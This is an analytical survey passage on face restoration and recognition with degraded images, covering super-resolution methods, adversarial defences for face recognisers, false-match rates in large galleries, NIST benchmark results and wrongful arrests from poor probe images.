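*Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that averages two draws. Averaging improved the ratio by 0.65 decibels on one dataset and 0.99 on another, but it did not improve recognition. The share of searches that ranked the right person first stayed at 53.20% on the first dataset and fell from 50.67% to 48.44% on the second.

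Embedding losses reward identity directly. Hwang, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification*, train their network with

$$\|x_{SR}-x\|_1+\|f(x_{SR})-f(x)\|_1$$

where $x$ is the original large image, $x_{SR}$ the network's reconstruction and $f$ an ArcFace recogniser. The first term compares pixels and the second compares embeddings. As with denoisers, the network may learn to add patterns that mean something only to $f$.

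### Better input without more evidence

Restoring a single image cannot add evidence about who is in it. Let $P$ be the person, $Y$ the poor image and $T(Y)$ the restored one. Then

$$I(P;T(Y))\leq I(P;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This result, the data processing inequality, holds however many faces the restoration network was trained on, because its only information about the person in this picture comes from $Y$. The random draws of a diffusion model add no information either, since they are independent of who the person is.

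The inequality limits what the best possible recogniser could do, and real recognisers fall well short of that. A colour image of 14 by 14 pixels takes 4,704 bits to store, while 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. Most of the image's bits describe lighting, pose and other things that don't identify anyone. Even so, a small face may contain more evidence than a recogniser trained on sharp photographs can use. Restoration adds no evidence, but it can raise accuracy by making the face look more like the training photographs.

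A second image of the same person adds evidence. Suppose each poor image gives an embedding of length 1 whose similarity to that of a clean photograph is 0.40, and the errors in different images are independent. Averaging four such embeddings halves the length of the error and raises the similarity to about 0.66. Consecutive video frames usually share blur, lighting and pose, so their errors are correlated and the gain is smaller.

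A good reference photograph can supply details that the poor image has lost. Hu and colleagues point out that such a photograph is hard to obtain because it has to show the same person as the poor image, and in an investigation that person's identity is usually unknown. If an investigator restores a probe using a suspect's enrolled photograph as the reference, the network may copy the suspect's features into the probe, so a higher match score afterwards is not evidence that the probe shows the suspect. The reference has to come from a source that already establishes that both images show the same person, such as an unbroken video track.

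### An early use against computed perturbations

Researchers also tried super-resolution as a defence against attacks. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) worked with general photographs, not faces. They reduced the noise with a wavelet filter, which splits an image into coarse and fine detail and suppresses weak fine detail. They then enlarged the image with EDSR, a super-resolution network trained on ordinary high-quality photographs, and passed the result to an unchanged classifier.

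Mustafa and colleagues argue that natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images, that a computed perturbation pushes an image off this surface, and that super-resolution moves it back. They plotted the classifier's features for 100 images. The attacked images formed a separate group from the clean ones, and super-resolution moved them back towards the clean group. The plot is consistent with the explanation but does not show that super-resolution works as a defence for this reason.

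They report strong results in what they call a gray-box setting, which usually means that the attacker knows the classifier but not the defence. They also chose a filter without a usable gradient to make the defence harder to attack. An informed attacker can often get around this by using a smooth approximation of the filter to compute the perturbation, so the results are weak evidence of how well the defence resists adaptive attacks.

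### Restoring noisy and blurred faces

Restoration is a more natural fit for random corruption, and Kang and colleagues tested three restoration networks on their corrupted LFW images. GFPGAN is an adversarial generator, CodeFormer uses a codebook, and DiffBIR is a diffusion model. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over nineteen recognisers.

| Corruption | GFPGAN | CodeFormer | DiffBIR |
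|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +8.92 | +8.18 | +4.03 |
| Shot noise | +11.53 | +10.67 | +5.06 |
| Impulse noise | +6.19 | +5.45 | +4.80 |
| Speckle noise | +8.44 | +6.86 | +3.63 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | +20.67 | +22.27 | +17.97 |
| Defocus blur | −1.34 | −2.79 | −7.61 |
| Low contrast | −1.58 | −2.24 | −10.53 |
| Fog | −0.06 | −0.69 | −7.09 |
| JPEG compression | −0.21 | −0.65 | −1.54 |
| Random occlusion | −1.24 | −2.03 | −1.95 |
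| All 20 corruptions | +2.63 | +2.25 | −0.05 |

The overall gains come entirely from noisy images. On the other fifteen corruptions, GFPGAN lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 points, CodeFormer by 0.6 and DiffBIR by 2.4.

The main OODFace results are averages over five severity levels, but these changes in accuracy cannot be. The recogniser trained with an ordinary softmax loss averaged 64.73% under salt-and-pepper noise, so the reported gain of 37.52 points from CodeFormer would bring it to 102.25%. The changes for individual recognisers also correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 6,000, as they would if they came from a single severity level.

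For Gaussian noise, that level was most likely the middle one, with $\sigma=0.18$. At the two milder levels, GFPGAN's gain of 23.77 points would take SphereFace above 100%. At the two more severe levels, the restored scores would vary widely between recognisers for no obvious reason, whereas at the middle level they are close together. The next table adds the published changes to the accuracy at the middle level.

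| Recogniser | Clean | Noisy, $\sigma=0.18$ | With GFPGAN | With CodeFormer | With DiffBIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 98.20% | 71.30% | 95.07% | 94.40% | 89.05% |
| ShuffleNet | 99.43% | 80.45% | 97.65% | 97.27% | 93.25% |
| TopoFR | 99.78% | 86.52% | 98.67% | 97.55% | 93.95% |
| ArcFace | 99.50% | 96.47% | 97.89% | 97.17% | 93.84% |
| AdaFace | 99.83% | 98.02% | 97.49% | 96.02% | 90.95% |

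When the level was right, GFPGAN raised the five recognisers from a range of 71% to 98% to between 95% and 99%. The recogniser's own tolerance of noise hardly matters once another network has removed the noise. TopoFR's rise from 86.52% to 98.67% also illustrates the information argument. The evidence must have been in the noisy pictures, since GFPGAN had nothing else to work from, but TopoFR could not use it.

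Restoration also limits a good recogniser's performance. AdaFace scored higher on the noisy images than on any restored version of them, and restoring them with DiffBIR lowered its score by 7 points.

The pattern was similar for defocus blur. GFPGAN raised SphereFace's accuracy by 10.15 points and lowered AdaFace's by 10.63. FaceNet, which had the highest average on blurred faces without restoration, lost 6.60 points with GFPGAN, 10.43 with CodeFormer and 12.47 with DiffBIR.

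The results for noise and blur probably differ because noise adds false detail to an otherwise intact face, which a restoration network can remove, whereas blur destroys real detail, which the network has to invent. The small changes for JPEG compression are weaker evidence for this, because compression did little harm and left almost nothing to recover. Defocus blur did serious harm, so a network that could restore the lost detail could have helped much more.

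Restoring an image that is already good can also cause recognition errors. Colour shift hardly affects recognisers, so results on colour-shifted images give some idea of this effect. AdaFace misjudged about 0.2% of colour-shifted pairs without restoration, about 0.4% after restoration with GFPGAN and about 0.9% after DiffBIR. An operator who restores every image would risk similar increases in errors on the good ones, so it makes more sense to restore only images with heavy noise. Kang and colleagues suggest research on systems that choose a defence according to the corruption.

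The restoration results cover only the open-source recognisers, which received aligned faces. The commercial services mostly failed because they found no face in the noisy picture. Restoration might help there too, if the restoration network can handle a face that has not been located and aligned.

### Small faces and several images

FASR++, the method of dos Santos and colleagues, starts from one small image of a person and uses other small images of the same person as support. An AdaFace recogniser computes an embedding for each supporting image. A small network $\delta$ then merges the embeddings in pairs:

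$$F_{out}=\frac{F_1+F_2}{2}+\delta(F_1,F_2)$$

The network learns to produce a merged embedding close to the one from large versions of the same pictures and far from a different person's. FASR++ averages the merged pairs and passes the result to a diffusion model together with the first small image. It then averages two samples from the model to produce the final face, which AdaFace compares with the gallery.

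The correction $\delta$ raised the embeddings' mean similarity to the person's gallery photograph from 0.162, with averaging alone, to 0.350. The first figure was low even with more than eight supporting images for each person. Averaging should have removed most of the errors in the small images if they were independent, so the low figure suggests that they are largely shared. This fits the earlier finding that the embeddings of very poor face images gather in one cluster regardless of whom they show.

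The first test by dos Santos and colleagues used 500 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with one large gallery photograph per person. They shrank the probes and supporting images from 128 by 128 pixels to 16 by 16. The second test used 90 people from Quis-Campi, a surveillance dataset with gallery photographs taken under controlled conditions. Each person had five probes, which also served as the supporting images. The probes came from real surveillance cameras, but the researchers shrank them too.

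The table gives the share of searches that ranked the right person first and the AUC, which is the probability that a random genuine pair scores higher than a random impostor pair. Plain enlargement means interpolation without a network.

| Method | Images used | CelebA, ranked first | CelebA, AUC | Quis-Campi, ranked first | Quis-Campi, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain enlargement | One | 11.80% | 0.885 | 31.11% | 0.815 |
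| GFPGAN | One | 19.80% | 0.865 | 17.78% | 0.789 |
| SR3, diffusion | One | 44.60% | 0.936 | 46.00% | 0.914 |
| SDE-SR, diffusion | One | 45.60% | 0.933 | 47.11% | 0.916 |
| FASR, without $\delta$ | Several | 53.20% | 0.946 | 50.67% | 0.917 |
| FASR++ | Several | 59.60% | 0.951 | 52.22% | 0.918 |

FASR++ gained 47.8 points over plain enlargement on CelebA and 21.1 on Quis-Campi. SDE-SR, which uses one image, gained 33.8 and 16.0 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on the extra images. On Quis-Campi, FASR++ found seven more people in 450 searches than FASR did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

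GFPGAN did much worse than the diffusion models, and on Quis-Campi it did worse than no restoration. The comparison may favor the FASR models, because they learned to undo the same kind of shrinking used in the test, while GFPGAN's developers designed it for unknown mixtures of damage.

FASR++ might do less well elsewhere for other reasons too. The same AdaFace model supplies the embeddings that guide the diffusion model and evaluates the restored faces, so they might not help another recogniser as much. The network $\delta$ was trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of celebrity photographs that may include some of the people in the CelebA test. Making two draws of 2,000 steps each also takes about 4,000 passes through the diffusion network for every probe, which is too slow for live video.

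Hwang and colleagues combine images earlier and more closely. Their network computes an embedding of each small face, merges the embeddings with an attention layer, and uses the merged embedding to guide three rounds of image correction. After each round, it recomputes the embeddings from the improved faces. They enlarged faces from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels and tested on two celebrity video datasets, VFHQ and CelebV-HQ.

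Identity was measured as the ArcFace similarity between each restored face and the large original. Restoring from one image gave a similarity of 0.674, slightly below the 0.685 of VQFR, a codebook method. Restoring from two images gave 0.792. Adding a third, fourth or fifth image made no significant difference, perhaps because frames from the same video share most of their errors.

The second image also reduced the squared pixel error by almost half. This reduction is surprisingly large, because the second image affects the restored face only through the merged embedding, which should mostly describe identity rather than the pixels of a particular frame.

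ArcFace is used both in the training loss and to measure similarity, which could inflate the similarity score. In one experiment, Hwang and colleagues replaced ArcFace in the network with TopoFR, and the similarity was 0.796. If they still used ArcFace to measure similarity, most of the gain does not depend on using the same recogniser for training and evaluation.

The test is easier than recognition because it compares a restored face with the photograph it came from, which has the same pose, lighting and expression, rather than with an enrolled photograph taken on another day. It also has no gallery of faces and no comparison with plain enlargement. The paper's re-identification experiment does use a gallery, and the right person came first in 90.3% of searches, but it used whole-body images, in which clothing and build also help.

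### Invented identity details

The developers of these methods acknowledge that restoration can change who a face appears to show. According to dos Santos and colleagues, most super-resolution algorithms tend to distort identity, and GFPGAN changed people's apparent age in some of their examples. Their own method failed to restore one person's glasses and, in another picture, smeared the glasses and the sun's reflection around the eyes. Hu and colleagues write that, without additional guidance, methods that take facial detail from generative models often have trouble staying faithful to the input.

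Some training goals make a network more likely to invent facial details. Hu and colleagues want restored faces to look better than typical training photographs, most of which score between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale of visual quality, so they train their network to raise the scores its output gets from automatic quality raters. None of the three losses in this stage compares face embeddings. Hu and colleagues warn that if a rater scores blue eyes higher, the network could learn to give people blue eyes, and they average several raters to reduce such biases. Averaging helps only if the raters do not share the same bias.

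The usual measures of image quality do not measure whether identity has changed. On CelebA, the super-resolution network SwinIR had a worse peak signal-to-noise ratio than plain enlargement (21.76 decibels against 23.27), yet it put the right person first in 40.40% of searches, compared with 11.80% for plain enlargement. A sharp face with slightly misplaced edges can have a larger pixel error than a blurred one and still be much easier to recognise. Sharp images of the wrong person can also score well on any measure that ignores identity.

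Similarity to the original large photograph is a more direct measure, but in real use there is no original. An operator could instead run a diffusion model several times on the small image and compare the embeddings of the results. Wide differences between them show that the small image did not contain enough information to determine the identity. Agreement does not rule out an error, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

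It is harder to tell from these experiments whether invented details cause false matches. Kang and colleagues report accuracy, which combines false matches with missed ones. In the two FASR++ tests, the gallery always included the person being searched for, so the tests cannot show how often restoration would cause a stranger to be matched to someone in the gallery. Even so, the searches ranked the wrong person first 40.4% of the time on CelebA and 47.8% of the time on Quis-Campi.

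On CelebA, with GFPGAN, the share of searches that ranked the correct person first rose by 8 points, but the AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.865, meaning that genuine and impostor pairs became harder to separate overall. The drop could come from higher impostor scores, lower genuine scores or both. To find out, a researcher would have to fix the threshold before restoration and count the false matches after it.

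Restoration probably causes some false matches. When the input contains little detail about a feature, the network fills it in based on its training faces, and it may do so in the same way for two different people. If the system restores both images of an impostor pair, these shared details can raise their similarity score. Restoring only the probe is safer in this respect, although the added features may still resemble someone in a large gallery.

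Restoration could also cause a quality check to accept unusable faces. Siqi Deng and colleagues identified such faces by how close their embeddings lay to the cluster of unrecognisable images. A restored face looks like an ordinary sharp photograph, so its embedding may lie far from that cluster even when most of its features are invented. A system that uses both restoration and a quality check should therefore judge quality on the original image.

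### Restoring the image or retraining the recogniser

In principle, retraining the recogniser should do at least as well as restoration. A restoration network followed by a recogniser is one longer network, and a sufficiently flexible recogniser could learn to give the same answers directly from the poor image. It would not have to produce a convincing picture, so it could leave missing details uncertain instead of choosing a value for each. How close a real recogniser comes to this depends on whether suitable training images are available.

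OODFace allows a few comparisons on the same LFW faces. For the recogniser trained with the ordinary softmax loss, GFPGAN raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 7.80 points, while none of the three simple filters helped. The two adversarially trained versions of this recogniser scored 2.7 and 10.4 points below the ordinary one. Restoration was clearly the better choice in these comparisons, even allowing for the different severity levels, but the filters and adversarial training are defences against computed perturbations.

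AdaFace is a fairer comparison because its training loss takes image quality into account. It averaged 92.92% over all five levels of Gaussian noise, nearly six points more than the 87.05% of an ArcFace model with the same architecture. (The printed AdaFace average of 87.68% covers only two of the five levels.) GFPGAN raised that ArcFace model's accuracy by 5.08 points, but it was tested at only one noise level, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that different training can help about as much as a restoration network, without any extra computation for each image. Differences in training photographs may account for part of AdaFace's lead. The most informative comparison would be with a recogniser retrained on the noisy faces, which Kang and colleagues did not test but recommend for future work.

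The FASR++ experiments leave out a similar comparison. The network $\delta$ already corrects the embeddings of small faces, so a system could skip the diffusion model and compare the merged embedding with the gallery directly. Dos Santos and colleagues report how similar the merged embedding is to the correct gallery photograph, but not how often such a search would succeed. If the success rate were close to 59.60%, generating a face image would add little except computation. Their baseline of 11.80% also used a single enlarged image and a recogniser not adapted to faces 16 pixels wide, so the improvement over it doesn't show how much restoration would help an adapted recogniser.

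Retraining can also have drawbacks. In Dilaver and Riggan's tests, a fully retrained network gained little on poor images and did worse than their adapter method on side views. An operator who cannot retrain the recogniser can reasonably restore noisy images instead, as long as they recheck the threshold on restored impostor pairs and keep the original image for anyone who reviews the match.

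## Large numbers of identities, in tests and in use

Many of the tests described so far involved a few thousand people at most, while a police or border database can hold millions. A claim that face recognition works for "many identities" can refer to the people in the training set, the gallery or the test. Extra people in the training set usually help a recogniser tell strangers apart. Extra people in the gallery make its task harder, because each is another chance of a false match. Extra people in the test don't change how well the recogniser works, but they let researchers measure rarer errors.

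### The chance of a false match in a search

Suppose a system compares a probe with $N$ enrolled people, none of whom is the person in the picture. If each comparison has a false match rate $f$, the chance that a single comparison correctly gives no match is $1-f$, and the chance that all $N$ do is $(1-f)^N$. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

If the false match rate $f$ is one in a million per comparison, the chance of at least one false match in a search is about 0.1% for a gallery of 1,000 people, 9.5% for 100,000 and 63% for a million. In a gallery of 12 million, a false match is almost certain.

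The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent and that every probe has the same $f$. In practice, some probes resemble many people and others resemble nobody. Suppose that 1% of probes have a false match rate of one in 10,000 and the rest never match a stranger. The average rate is still one in a million, and a search of 1,000 people returns a false match about 0.1% of the time, as before. But in a gallery of a million, only 1% of searches return a false match, rather than the 63% calculated from the formula, and each of those returns about 100 strangers. A test with a small gallery would not reveal the difference. Even if these assumptions fail, the chance of a false match cannot exceed $Nf$, where $f$ is the average rate.

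Relatives can also cause false positives. For *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a report for NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) took pairs of twins, enrolled one twin from each pair alongside 640,000 police mugshots, and then searched for the other. With a typical algorithm, the enrolled twin very often scored above a threshold set to let only one search in 1,000 return a false positive. The more of a population the gallery covers, the more likely it is to contain a given person's twin.

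To keep the chance of a false match in a search of $N$ enrolled faces at a low level $F$, an operator needs the false match rate per comparison, $f$, to be about $F/N$. Grother and colleagues worked through an example of 331,201 searches for people who were not among the 12 million enrolled. An algorithm that compares every probe with every enrolled face makes almost 4 trillion comparisons. If 0.25% of the searches return a false positive, there are 828 errors, or about one per 5 billion comparisons. They add that this conversion is meaningful only for algorithms that make $N$ separate comparisons, and some do not.

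### What a small test can measure

The standard LFW test has only 3,000 impostor pairs, too few to show whether a recogniser reaches such a low rate. If the true false match rate is $f$ and the pairs are independent, a recogniser gets all of them right with probability $(1-f)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $f$ is one in 1,000. So a perfect result shows only, with 95% confidence, that $f$ is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a search of a million people would return 1,000 strangers on average.

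If a test of $n$ independent pairs produces no errors, it puts the error rate below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million error-free pairs, and showing that it is below one in 5 billion takes about 15 billion. The 13,233 images in LFW can form more than 87 million pairs, but pairs that share a photograph or a person are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent pairs.

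Grother and colleagues call LFW an easy task because researchers usually score it near the equal error rate (EER), where the system accepts many strangers. MegaFace, a later and much larger search test, usually places the right photograph among up to a million others. Its main measure is how often the right person ranks first, which requires no threshold. Checking for duplicate passports or licences does require a threshold, and Grother and colleagues say the galleries searched can hold up to 100 million people.

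### One defence on LFW and MegaFace

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested a defence on LFW and MegaFace. Their MegaFace test left out the million-photograph gallery and used ten photographs of each of 80 people from FaceScrub, the celebrity collection that supplies MegaFace's probes. This gives 7,200 genuine and 632,000 impostor pairs if each pair counts twice, presumably because they attacked each image in turn. The impostor pairs come from only 3,160 pairings of people, and the test has far fewer people than LFW.

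The defence develops perturbation inactivation, which rebuilds each face from a selected set of eigenvectors and discards the rest of the image. In the new version, one network extracts a list of 512 noise features from the image, and a memory compares them with 128 stored noise patterns. A final layer uses the result to give each of the top 1,500 eigenvectors a probability of being kept. During training, the system draws ten selections for each attacked face and scores each one:

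$$8\cos\big(f(\hat x),f(x)\big)-\|\hat x-x\|-0.003\,k$$

Here $x$ is the clean face, $\hat x$ is the rebuilt face, $f$ is the ArcFace recogniser and $k$ is the number of eigenvectors kept. As in perturbation inactivation, selections that score above average become more probable. However, this method trains on computed perturbations instead of Gaussian noise, and it compares embeddings as well as pixels.

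The table gives equal error rates. The attacker altered one image of each pair by 4% of its length and did not take the defence into account.

| Condition | LFW | MegaFace subset |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.44% | 1.31% |
| No attack, new defence | 1.01% | 2.23% |
| PGD attack, no defence | 99.71% | 99.09% |
| PGD attack, perturbation inactivation | 29.77% | 33.37% |
| PGD attack, new defence | 14.19% | 18.63% |

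On clean images, the defence raised the equal error rate (EER) by 0.57 percentage points on LFW and 0.92 points on the MegaFace subset. The relative increase was larger on LFW, where the EER rose by a factor of 2.3, compared with 1.7 on MegaFace. These results therefore don't show that the defence does more harm on one dataset than on the other. It also gave similar protection on both, though the EER under attack was 4.4 points higher on MegaFace.

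The new method's lead over perturbation inactivation was less consistent against an attacker who saw only accept-or-reject answers. After 10,000 steps on LFW, the mean squared size of a successful dodging perturbation was 52% larger with the new method than with perturbation inactivation, but on the MegaFace subset it was only 3% larger.

Ren and colleagues tested an informed attacker only on LFW, where the EER rose from 14.19% to 38.68%. This attack was probably weaker than it could have been, because the attacker passed each image through a fixed projection onto all 1,500 eigenvectors and did not follow the gradient through the network that selects them. The resulting perturbations raised the EER of the undefended recogniser to only 54.86%, compared with 99.71% for the ordinary attack.

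An operator can't tell from any of these figures how the defence would work in a large search. At an EER of 2.23%, the system accepts 2.23% of strangers, so a search of 1,000 people would return about 22 false matches. The researchers had 632,000 impostor pairs, so they could at least have reported the miss rate at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

### Training on many people

A developer can also train the recogniser to resist attacks, but this takes more resources as the number of people in the training set grows. The original MS-Celeb-1M collection held about 10 million images of 100,000 people, and a cleaned version has 3.8 million images of 85,000, according to *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network* (2018). The newer Glint360K includes about 360,000 people, and the cleaned version of WebFace260M includes about two million.

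The classifier's last layer stores 512 numbers per person, which comes to 44 million numbers for 85,000 people, 184 million for 360,000 and about a billion for two million. Training normally also stores a gradient and a running average for each number, so the last layer alone takes about 12 gigabytes for two million people. The network must also score every image against every person, so a batch of 1,024 images produces 2 billion scores, which take another 8 gigabytes. Developers can spread this work over several processors or score each image against a random sample of the other people.

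Adversarial training with a nine-step attack needs about ten times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. If the attack tries to raise the classification loss, each step also needs new scores against everyone in the training set. An attack that only compares embeddings avoids these scores but still needs the extra passes. A single-step attack needs about twice the computation of ordinary training.

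Deb and colleagues tested single-step adversarial training, which takes less computation, on CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of 10,575 people. They trained the FaceNet recogniser once in the ordinary way and once with the single-step attack. Accuracy on clean LFW images was 99.13% with ordinary training and 98.27% with adversarial training, which means about twice as many errors. Both models used the same training photographs, so the photographs can't explain the loss. The nine-step models in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues lost much more accuracy, perhaps partly because their training attack was stronger. In 2020, Deb and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown whether adversarial training could scale to large datasets.

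At least one paper, *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization* (2019), describes robust training on CASIA-WebFace, VGGFace2 (3.31 million images of 9,131 people) and a refined version of MS-Celeb-1M. The method, MTER, adds a loss on triplets of images, two of one person and one of another. The researchers tested it against attackers who tried to impersonate any of five target people.

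Ren and colleagues later included MTER in a comparison, where it did badly against PGD, a strong attack. Its EER was 61.06% on LFW and 66.95% on the MegaFace subset. Against perturbations transferred from other networks, its EER was 39.16%, almost the same as the undefended recogniser's 39.71%. They used the published implementation but don't say which dataset it was trained on, so the results don't show whether training on more people helps.

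Published work on robust training with Glint360K or WebFace260M seems to be very rare, if it exists at all. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Training on more people and photographs might make this loss smaller, but that remains untested at the scale of these datasets.

### A higher threshold and lower scores

In use, a large gallery and a poor probe image make each other's effects worse. The operator of a large gallery has to raise the threshold to limit false matches, while noise or blur lowers the scores of genuine matches towards that threshold.

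For example, suppose strangers' scores are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.07. Genuine scores are distributed around 0.70 for clean probes and 0.45 for noisy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both cases. The operator allows one in 1,000 searches for people who are not enrolled to return a false match. With these invented figures, the results are:

| People enrolled | Threshold | Clean probes missed | Noisy probes missed |
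|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | Under 0.001% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.01% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.42 | 0.3% | 38% |

Noise that causes a 1% miss rate in verification causes a 38% miss rate in a search of a million people. Twins and lookalikes probably give real impostor scores more extreme values than a normal distribution has, which would push the threshold even higher.

An investigator can search without a threshold and look at the highest-scoring candidates. The right person then ranks first unless a stranger scores higher. In the example, the best-scoring stranger typically reaches about 0.25 in a gallery of 3,000 and 0.34 in a gallery of a million, so the right person would lose first place in roughly 2% and 13% of noisy searches, respectively. Both rates are much lower than 38%, but someone now has to look at the candidates from every search.

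### NIST's results by gallery size and image type

NIST runs the largest public tests of this kind, on photographs that developers never see. The next table gives the lowest miss rates in NIST's March 2023 results, as restated in *FRVT 1:N Identification* by Neurotechnology, one of the competing companies. The third column uses a threshold at which 0.3% of searches for people who are not enrolled return a false positive, and the fourth uses no threshold.

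| Probe | Images enrolled | Missed at the threshold | Right person not first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 12 million mugshots | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| Mugshot | 1.6 million mugshots | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Border camera | 1.6 million visa photographs | 0.16% | 0.09% |
| Webcam | 1.6 million mugshots | 0.65% | 0.54% |
| Kiosk | 1.6 million visa photographs | 4.77% | 3.87% |
| Side view | 1.6 million mugshots | 5.89% | 5.17% |

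For the best algorithms, the type of image mattered much more than the size of the gallery. A gallery 7.5 times as large raised the miss rate from 0.10% to 0.12%, while webcam probes raised it to 0.65%. Gallery size mattered more for Neurotechnology's algorithm, whose miss rate at the threshold rose from 0.26% to 0.65%.

In kiosk searches, where the probes were poor, the same algorithm failed to rank the right person first 5.10% of the time. The miss rate rose to 24.12% when the score also had to meet the threshold. In roughly a fifth of the searches, the right person came first but with a score below the threshold.

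The kiosk pictures are difficult mainly because of pose and cropping. People look down at the touchscreen, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and the camera cuts off part of the face of many tall or short users. The webcam pictures more closely resemble the degraded images in laboratory tests, with low contrast, cheap optics, heavy JPEG compression and a size of 240 by 240 pixels. But an operator pointed the webcam at a person standing in front of it. Nobody does this with a ceiling camera in a shop, so the error on surveillance images is probably higher than 0.65%.

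NEC's *NIST Validation* reports that one of the company's algorithms missed 0.17% of mugshot probes and 1.20% of webcam probes in 2022, with false positives in 0.1% of searches. The miss rate was about seven times as high for webcam pictures as for mugshots at the same false-positive rate. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reports that Idemia had an error rate of 0.12% for 12 million mugshots in the 2023 results. ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives 0.15% for NEC.

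In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in NIST's mugshot searches, including the one with 12 million people. It also claimed over 40% fewer errors on border pictures than its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, so the size of the company's lead is unclear.

Algorithms have improved quickly at strict thresholds. In the 2021 report, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people in a gallery of 12 million when only one search in 1,000 could return a false positive. Grother and colleagues explain that misses rose steeply when the false positive rate was lowered further, because the lowest genuine scores overlapped with the highest impostor scores. Poor pictures and ageing caused the low genuine scores, while the high impostor scores came from twins, lookalikes and a few people enrolled under two names. In an earlier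 edition, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones.

### Blurred and small probes

NIST's tests include several kinds of camera, but they do not vary blur or resolution step by step. Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, using MORPH, a collection of good-quality photographs. Their version of MORPH has about 127,000 images of 26,400 African-American and Caucasian men and women. They used each person's newest picture as the probe and the older ones as the gallery.

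They tested an ArcFace model trained on Glint360K, and AdaFace and MagFace models trained on a refined version of MS-Celeb-1M. For each probe, they recorded the highest similarity score with another image of the same person and the highest with an image of anyone else. Then they blurred or shrank the probes and repeated the searches.

As the probes got worse, the scores for the right person fell, while the highest scores for strangers barely changed. This fits the earlier account of how unrecognisable faces cluster together, since only one image in each comparison was poor. However, the wrong person can still rank first if the right person's score falls far enough.

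With ArcFace, the wrong person came first in more than 1% of searches for women at the strongest blur. This blur had a standard deviation of 5 pixels on images 224 pixels wide, equivalent to 2.5 pixels on a crop 112 pixels wide. Sarıtaş and Ekenel found that blur slightly wider than this had almost no effect on LFW accuracy. The contrast was larger for small faces. Shrinking the probes to 28 by 28 pixels put the wrong person first in more than 10% of searches for women, while Sarıtaş and Ekenel's ArcFace model lost almost no accuracy on LFW faces of about that size.

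The comparison is rough because the two sets of photographs differ, but the formula predicts a gap of this kind. The recogniser has to reject only one stranger in an LFW impostor pair, while in a search it has to score the right person above the most similar of thousands.

Bhatta and colleagues call these errors false positive identifications, but NIST uses that term for searches where the person is not enrolled. Everyone they searched for was in the gallery, so their figures correspond to the last column of the NIST table, where the best algorithms were wrong for 0.08% of good mugshots in a gallery of 1.6 million.

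The results were similar for all three recognisers, although AdaFace and MagFace were trained with losses that take image quality into account. The ArcFace model was still affected by low image quality despite being trained on hundreds of thousands of people. Real searches could give worse results, because Bhatta and colleagues supplied faces that had already been found and aligned.

Under strong blur or shrinking, the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-American and Caucasian people. Even with sharp probes, the women's scores were closer to causing errors. With ArcFace, the lowest thousandth of African-American women's genuine scores overlapped with the highest thousandth of their stranger scores, while neither group of men had such an overlap. Differences in the number of people and photographs each group has in the gallery can account for part of such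 a gap. When Bhatta and colleagues gave every group 2,797 people with one enrolled image each, the differences shrank but the order of the groups did not change.

Police and other users may want to measure the blur and resolution of a probe image before relying on a search. Both are easy to estimate, and users could set limits for each by running tests with their own recogniser and gallery.

### Misidentifications by police

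Poor-quality probe images have contributed to wrongful arrests. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) refers to several documented cases and says they have led researchers to study how surveillance images reduce the accuracy of searches.

In the best-known case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A search of a state database using a dark, grainy still from the shop's security video had returned an old driving licence photograph of him. A security contractor who had watched the video but not seen the theft in person then picked him out of a photo line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

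A wrong name can top a candidate list even when the algorithm has made no ranking error. In an investigative search, the threshold is effectively zero, so the software always returns the most similar faces. Grother and colleagues point out that the false positive rate is therefore 100%, because every search for someone who is not enrolled returns candidates. The algorithm has ranked candidates wrongly only if the right person is enrolled and a stranger scores higher. Investigators often cannot tell which has happened, because they don't know who the person in the image is.

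Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the person they want is in the database for 600 of them. If good probe images put the right person first in 99.9% of those 600 searches, the top candidate is right 599 times and wrong 401 times. If poor images lower this to 90%, the top candidate is right 540 times and wrong 460 times. Poor image quality adds about 60 errors in this example, but the other 400 would occur even with a perfect algorithm. An investigator therefore can't tell from a recogniser's published accuracy alone how likely the first candidate is to be the right person.

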